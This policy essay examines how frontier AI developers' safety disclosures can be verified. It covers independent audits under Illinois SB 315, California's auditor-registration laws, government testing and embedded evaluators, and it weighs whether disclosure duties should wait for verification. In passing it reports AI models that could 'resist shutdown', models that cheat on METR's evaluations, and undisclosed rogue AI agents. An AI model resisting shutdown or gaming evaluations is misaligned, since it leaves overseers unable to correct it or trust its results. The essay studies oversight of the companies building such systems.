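Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Each large developer must retain its own auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and presumably pays the auditor. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its obligations, including those in the framework it wrote for itself. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General get the full report, as the National Law Review explains. The official summary of the bill, in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, mentions rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, but does not mention random assignment, central payment or repeat tests.

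The law is still a large improvement on California's SB 53, because an outside auditor will see evidence behind the company's statements and officials will be able to read the auditor's findings. An agency that receives several full reports can also compare them and ask why one auditor tested something that another ignored.

An auditor hired by the developer will have the same reason to please her client as auditors in Gujarat had before the reform. If she finds that the developer broke its framework, she exposes it to a penalty, and it can replace her the following year. Gujarat's pollution board received full reports but stopped reading them carefully because it could not tell which were true.

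Reputation might protect Illinois from the same result. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. That risk is some deterrent, especially to a large accounting firm with hundreds of other clients to lose. But it only works if someone discovers the fraud, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that most corporate frauds stay hidden. Auditors also have a reputation among clients, who may value leniency and often drop an auditor who exposes them.

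Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat model without a new source of money. The state will already be charging large developers for the cost of running the law. If it added audit fees to that charge, it could choose and pay the auditors itself. If ten developers each needed a $1 million level 2 audit every year, the state would collect $10 million a year, and each developer would pay at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue, given the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

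Repeat tests would need more careful design for AI. Pollution readings can vary from day to day, but the colleges in Gujarat measured the same substances with the same equipment as the auditors, so a large difference was good evidence that the auditor was wrong. AI test results can differ greatly depending on the harness and the scoring rule, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A state that paid auditors for agreeing with a second team would first have to make both teams use the same model version, test and scoring. Repeat tests would then catch an auditor who invented results or skipped a test, but not two honest teams using the same poor test. A bonus for agreement might even discourage them from trying a better one.

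A yearly audit can also give false assurance because it goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an audit finished in August would have covered the older model. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as who approves a release, and an immediate review whenever there is a new model or an incident. They also suggest that a certificate should lapse automatically when the facts behind it change materially. Without such a rule, a company could cite last year's audit when advertising a model that the audit didn't cover.

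### Registered auditors in California

California has started by regulating auditors, without requiring anyone to hire one. AB 1405, one of two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, will make it illegal from 2029 to sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. It covers audits of the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law.

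According to Mondaq, auditors may not take on work if a financial or other interest would reasonably seem to impair their objectivity. They also may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An audit report must describe its own limits and state whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and the auditor must keep the evidence for at least ten years. The agency can investigate suspected violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

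SB 813, the second law, adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations. Each organisation will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and relevant funding.

A developer might choose to hire an auditor because the audit could help in court. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had the model audited under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome. It is unclear how much weight judges will give it. The rule could persuade cautious companies to buy a thorough audit, but it also gives companies a reason to look for the auditor most likely to approve of what they already do.

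| | Gujarat after the reform | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, by lot | The developer | The client |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Presumably the developer | Presumably the client |
| What does the auditor see? | The plant and its emissions | Evidence on compliance, under access rules in the act | Probably whatever the client agrees to show |
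| Who gets the report? | The plant and the pollution board | The agency and the Attorney General; a redacted summary for the public | The client; yearly reports to the state cover a verification organisation's methods and funding |
| Does anyone check the auditor? | Repeat measurements of 20% of readings | The official summary mentions no repeat tests | The agency can investigate and remove her from the register |
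| Does accuracy affect her pay? | Yes, in the second year | The official summary mentions no such rule | Mondaq's account mentions no such rule |

California's independence rules resemble the safeguards that Gujarat already had in 1996, such as qualifications, limits on long relationships between auditors and plants, and the threat of losing a certificate. Those safeguards did not prevent false reports while plants chose their auditors and nobody repeated the auditors' measurements. The California agency's power to investigate could do more if the agency uses it before a scandal. Lamoreaux's findings suggest that auditors work differently when an inspector can look at their files, and California will at least require auditors to keep the files.

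Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and start registering auditors that year. Newsom also asked for expert advice on having these organisations verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and on placing them inside frontier companies. The order doesn't itself require an audit, so the legislature would still have to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers, what they may see and who reads their reports.

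Other legislatures are considering audits. Virginia has told a commission to recommend how the state might license AI auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard. A federal law could replace the Illinois rules before the first audit takes place. That could strengthen or weaken verification, depending on whether the law lets developers choose their auditors.

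### Testing by governments

A government that tests models with its own staff doesn't depend on the developer for fees, and the developer can't replace it with a more lenient tester. However, the government has difficulty getting access to the models.

The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could therefore check a developer's answers to its requests against its own tests of the model, which is verification in the strict sense. However, access to source code is of little use without people who have the expertise to examine it.

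The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some frontier models before their release, but no British law requires developers to submit them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has also relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Testing before release is most useful for preventing harm, because the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release.

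Voluntary access can influence a government tester much as fees influence an auditor. If the tester published a harsh finding, the developer might give it less time with the next model, or none. Doing so would attract suspicion, and government testers have things the developer may want, such as knowledge of secret weapons research. But the tester still has to consider whether it will be invited back after a frank report. A law that guaranteed access would remove that worry and also cover developers that had never agreed to testing.

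Government testers can also become too close to an industry, especially if they hope to work in it later. Politicians can cut their budgets or leave posts empty, as the Federal Election Commission's lack of a quorum shows. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. But they think governments will probably have to take part in level 4 audits, because private firms lack the necessary legitimacy, enforcement powers and access to national security information.

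The two kinds of verifier could also check each other. A government team could repeat a few of a private auditor's tests each year, filling the role that engineering colleges had in Gujarat. This would take far fewer staff than auditing every developer directly, and the government would learn which auditors to trust.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a long period, so she could see how staff use an unreleased model, read the logs soon after an incident and notice when a worrying result is dropped from a draft. The confidential summaries that California receives concern this kind of internal work. At the pace of recent releases, she could also follow several models in a year, while a visiting auditor might see only one.

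The arrangement has some features of a level 3 audit, which lasts several years and involves continuous monitoring. But for level 3, Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditor, and would give her authority to examine any system or decision. An evaluator who is paid by the company and sees only what it chooses to show her might spend a year working there and still learn less than a level 2 auditor.

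Long contact can also bias evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the safety team every day may start to see problems from the team's side, even if nobody offers her anything. A state could limit this by rotating evaluators, as Gujarat did with its three-year rule, and by having a second team repeat some of their work. But rotation would require more evaluators, and there are already too few.

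The pledges would be easier to assess if the companies published the terms, including who selects the evaluators, who pays them, what they may examine, and whether they can report to a regulator without the company's permission. The last term probably matters most to a disclosure duty, because California would learn nothing from an evaluator who knew that a quarterly summary was false but could tell only the managers who had approved it.

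The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company that ignores it. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor and no public body sees the report, a lenient auditor will have even less to fear than auditors in Gujarat did before the reform. Those auditors' reports went to the pollution board.

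## Should AI disclosure duties wait for verification? The arguments

California has required large developers to publish frontier AI frameworks since January 2026 but does not require audits of them. Illinois will require both frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028. Supporters of either state's approach can cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047. It recommends "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and others have robust ways to verify their safety claims, but it takes no position on any particular bill.

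Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both could be right, but it is harder to say how long a state can safely rely on transparency alone.

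### The argument for verification

The case for verification has four premises:

1. Developers gain by understating the risks of their models.
2. Their misstatements stay hidden unless somebody with inside access can check.
3. Fines and lost reputation don't make up for a low chance of detection.
4. A duty that produces unreliable reports fails its purpose.

Even if all four claims are true, it doesn't follow that the duty should wait, since a state could collect filings now and start checking them later. To justify waiting, a critic would also have to show that unverified filings do harm.

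Developers don't always play down risk. The UK AI Security Institute found that unskilled attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, points out that these findings matched the companies' own assessments, and that both withheld the tools from the general public. Anthropic has also warned prospective investors that its models could "resist shutdown", according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which cites a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus.

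These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The match with the institute's findings shows how developers report when an outsider tests the same model, but not what they would write in a confidential summary that nobody can check. The warning to investors is general, so it delays no release, and securities law gives a company good reason to list every risk it can think of. A finding that a particular model had crossed a danger threshold could cost the company much more. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, so it would owe roughly $414 billion even if it paused.

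Some arguments on the other side are also exaggerated. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, claims that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats, and says they failed to disclose rogue AI agents. But a company that underestimated a threat may have missed it rather than withheld it.

Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator*, gave a better reason not to depend on candour. He was glad it was Anthropic that built Mythos, but said the country couldn't rely on "a less ethical CEO" and voluntary testing. The argument's first premise need only be that some developers gain by understating some risks, and a legislature can't know in advance which ones.

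Misstatements are hard to detect because much of the evidence is confidential, often for good reasons. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't solve this by itself, since many of the details also take expertise to interpret. Outsiders have still found a good deal. The Midas Project built its case against OpenAI from published documents, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own systems. But a bad result in an internal test gives outsiders no published promise to check or breached system to examine. ARI expects enforcement of SB 53 to depend on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and fears that it will reach only "fairly egregious cases".

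Unclear rules, rather than concealment, may explain some omissions. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear. An inspector who found such an incident in a company's logs might still be unable to tell whether the company had broken the law. In such cases, a clearer definition of what must be reported would help more than an inspector and cost less.

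The premise about penalties looks doubtful for the richest developers. Anthropic is reportedly seeking a valuation near $2 trillion. If exposure of a lie cut that by 1 per cent, its owners would lose $20 billion. Under the truth-telling condition, a detection probability of 0.05 per cent would then deter a lie worth $10 million:

$10 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.0005

But a lie that avoided a long delay might be worth $1 billion, and deterring it would take a 5 per cent chance of detection. Nobody knows whether investors would react that strongly to a false safety report, or whether they would even mind if the product kept selling. The risk of a big loss evidently doesn't deter every company. Large listed companies already face lawsuits and falling share prices when they lie, yet Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of them commit securities fraud in an average year.

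Whether a disclosure duty can work with unreliable reports depends on its purpose. British employers narrowed their pay gaps even though no official routinely checked the figures they reported, so a duty can improve conduct without verification. However, the law told those employers exactly what to calculate, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. An emergency agency preparing for a dangerous model also needs the report to be true, even if writing it improved the company's conduct.

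ARI also objects that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk that it has found. Even if an auditor confirmed the developer's report of the risk, the developer would have to act only if its own framework had promised action. Meeting this objection would require a safety standard, which verification can't replace.

### The argument for disclosure first

Supporters of starting with disclosure rely on four claims of their own:

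1. A published statement fixes what a company can later be held to.
2. Preparing a report forces a company to do internal work.
3. Early filings show a regulator which checks are worth building.
4. Audit standards written too soon may entrench poor methods.

A published promise can get a company into trouble. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Within months the Midas Project was using the framework to accuse OpenAI of breaking Californian law. Even the voluntary White House accord might have some force for this reason. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies that break their public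 commitments.

ARI replies that a developer can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, and that SB 53 allows the developer to admit that it does almost nothing about these risks. Both points are true, but the public would see the change, and a new policy shouldn't excuse a breach of the old one. Vagueness seems the more serious problem, since developers can avoid penalties by promising less. A legislature could require some commitments to be specific, and it wouldn't need an auditor to check whether they were.

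The claim about internal work is plausible but has little evidence. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment. But it worries that quarterly summaries will become a formality, because large developers must file them even when nothing has changed, and that they could bury real risks. One employee could probably produce a summary in an afternoon by reusing last quarter's text. Reason thinks the summaries will be useful only if the Office of Emergency Services analyses them and shares what it learns, but SB 53 doesn't even require the office to review them.

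Nobody has measured whether SB 53 has made developers test more. Researchers would struggle to repeat the British pay study with frontier developers because there are so few of them.

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed public reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and burden companies. SB 53 allows redactions, which address some of these concerns. But the more a developer redacts, the less an outsider can check, so the objection also supports having a verifier who can read the full text in confidence.

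The strongest support for learning from early filings comes from the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report calls the act a critical first step and recommends that California build a stronger system for evaluating models.

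Carnegie's support isn't independent of the 2025 California report, since some people worked on both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write Carnegie's, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI. Neither job shows that the advice was biased, but readers should know about both.

Using unverified filings to decide what to verify is circular. The American nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out the largest share of serious falls, so an inspector who used those rates to choose where to go would have visited the more honest homes. California could make the same mistake if it treated forty reassuring summaries as a sign that internal use needed little attention. Filings are more useful for deciding what to check when they describe what a developer did, such as which tests it ran and who scored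 them, than when they report only that the risk was low.

So far California seems to have learned more from incidents than from its confidential filings. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, led officials to propose wider incident reporting. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The same could still be said in December of the summaries of internal-use risk, because the public hasn't seen any.

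Waiting for better evidence would do less harm if AI were not advancing. Jake Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI's capabilities are growing much faster than the capacity to check them. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will rise from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030. If these projections are roughly right, a regulator that waited from 2027 until 2030 to learn how to audit would start with about seven times as many models.

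The worry about premature standards deserves more weight. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol varied 24-fold depending on how METR scored cheating. A law that had fixed one scoring rule in 2025 might have required auditors to report the wrong figure for years. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal or infeasible, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

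Governments may also lack the people to write a good standard. Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026) that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any frontier AI experience. Officials had hired someone with that experience to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then fired him within days. Ball works for OpenAI, which would be subject to any standard the government wrote, but he said he was not speaking for the company.

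However, a law can require verification without specifying the method. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act partly because the bill leaves technical decisions to outside experts, who can change their tests as models change. A state could specify even less at first by only requiring developers to keep their test records and show them to officials on request. With those records, officials wouldn't need an approved list of tests to find out whether a developer's summary left one out.

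ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes introducing verification in phases. The federal government would examine developers itself and accredit private verifiers, whose findings would help improve the next round of standards. Developers would choose their verifiers at first, but in the final phase the government would assign one for each type of risk. The plan would need the expert officials whom Ball couldn't find.

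The practice of letting developers choose their auditors could become entrenched, because firms that depended on it would presumably defend it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money if it misjudged a model's risk, so it would have a reason to examine the model closely. This might work well for ordinary cyberattacks, but for a catastrophe, insurers would have no past claims on which to base a price, and the damage could exceed their total assets.

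Disclosure laws can also become outdated. Reason notes that after 16 months, developers often need only half as much computing to reach the same capability. At that rate, after four years they could match a model at California's threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 wouldn't cover the new model unless the legislature changed the threshold. A premature audit rule might be worse, because companies and auditors would have built their business around it, but the risk of bad early choices doesn't particularly favor disclosure.

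### False assurance and displaced rules

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, attacked mandatory disclosure much more broadly in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that it works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies explain them well, and ordinary people read, understand and use them, which rarely happens. They say lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway because it looks cheap and meets little opposition, and that it can take the place of a rule that would have done more.

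Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* makes a similar charge against SB 53. It argues that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". It attributes California's choice of disclosure partly to the influence of the companies, which can accept reporting costs much more easily than a ban on releasing a model.

False assurance does harm only if someone takes less care because the filing or the law exists. Republican officials took less care because of George Santos's fundraising figures, but it is less clear who would do so with a frontier model. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that people don't read disclosures, a false statement in a system card will mislead few customers. A legislator who hears that California regulates catastrophic AI risk and moves on to other issues seems more likely to be falsely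 reassured.

Their examples also mostly involve consumers and patients, such as borrowers faced with loan documents. The main readers of a frontier AI framework are officials, researchers, rivals and watchdogs, one of which noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), by Richard Craswell, also a law professor, offers another answer. It separates disclosures that help buyers choose among existing products from those that lead sellers to improve what they offer. A duty could fail completely at the first and still succeed at the second, as the British pay figures suggest. None of this helps if the filing is both false and confidential, because a company that can safely file a reassuring summary has less reason to improve.

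The evidence on displacement is mixed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 doesn't require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so California might have had no law without the weaker bill. New York is a clearer case of displacement. Legislators there dropped their ban on models with unreasonable risk when they adopted much of California's text, although industry opposition might have defeated the ban anyway.

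According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the three state laws appear to be a coordinated set, in which Illinois added audits to what California and New York already required. OpenAI had voiced concerns about California's SB 53 but endorsed the Illinois bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". The endorsement suggests that the earlier laws had not exhausted companies' tolerance for regulation, though a developer may also find an audit easier to accept when it hires the auditor.

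If Congress adopts disclosure duties as a first step, it might never add verification. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. ARI disagrees, because state legislatures can amend a law fairly quickly while Congress may take years. A federal law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would cancel the Illinois audits and might leave nothing in their place for a long time. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn that quick fixes pile up and make later reform harder, and they want a new expert agency to enforce both safety testing and transparency. If Congress begins with disclosure, it could limit the risk by letting states require more or by setting a date for the first audits in the same act.

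### Disagreements of fact and of purpose

Part of this dispute is factual and could be tested. A state could compare a few randomly chosen confidential summaries with the underlying test records. If they matched, the case for a large auditing system would be weaker. But SB 53 gives California no right to those records, so even people who think developers can be trusted would need limited verification to show it.

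Ball doubts that federal officials could soon write a good standard, while Brundage and colleagues think private auditors could already do a basic audit. Both can be right, and a state could act on both views by paying outside auditors to examine records while it recruits its own staff. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend transparency and greater government expertise, without making either wait for the other. They consider both worthwhile even if the dangers of automated AI research prove unlikely.

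The sources want disclosure for different purposes, and no audit could settle which purpose it should serve. Carnegie's writers mainly want evidence for future policy, and incomplete filings can supply some of that if readers know what is missing. ARI wants to protect the public from a catastrophe, so it needs more than filings that are accurate on average. Bailey values transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments, which requires clear public commitments and someone who can tell whether developers kept them.

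The federal government has tried something close to verification without disclosure. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the group doesn't have to publish how it assesses models, and that the White House plans to keep the framework secret. If disclosure exists only to tell officials about danger, testing the models might work better than reading developers' reports. But the public couldn't tell whether officials had tested every company's models in the same way, or had ignored a bad result. De Mooy proposes publishing the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, as the government has long done with export controls on encryption.
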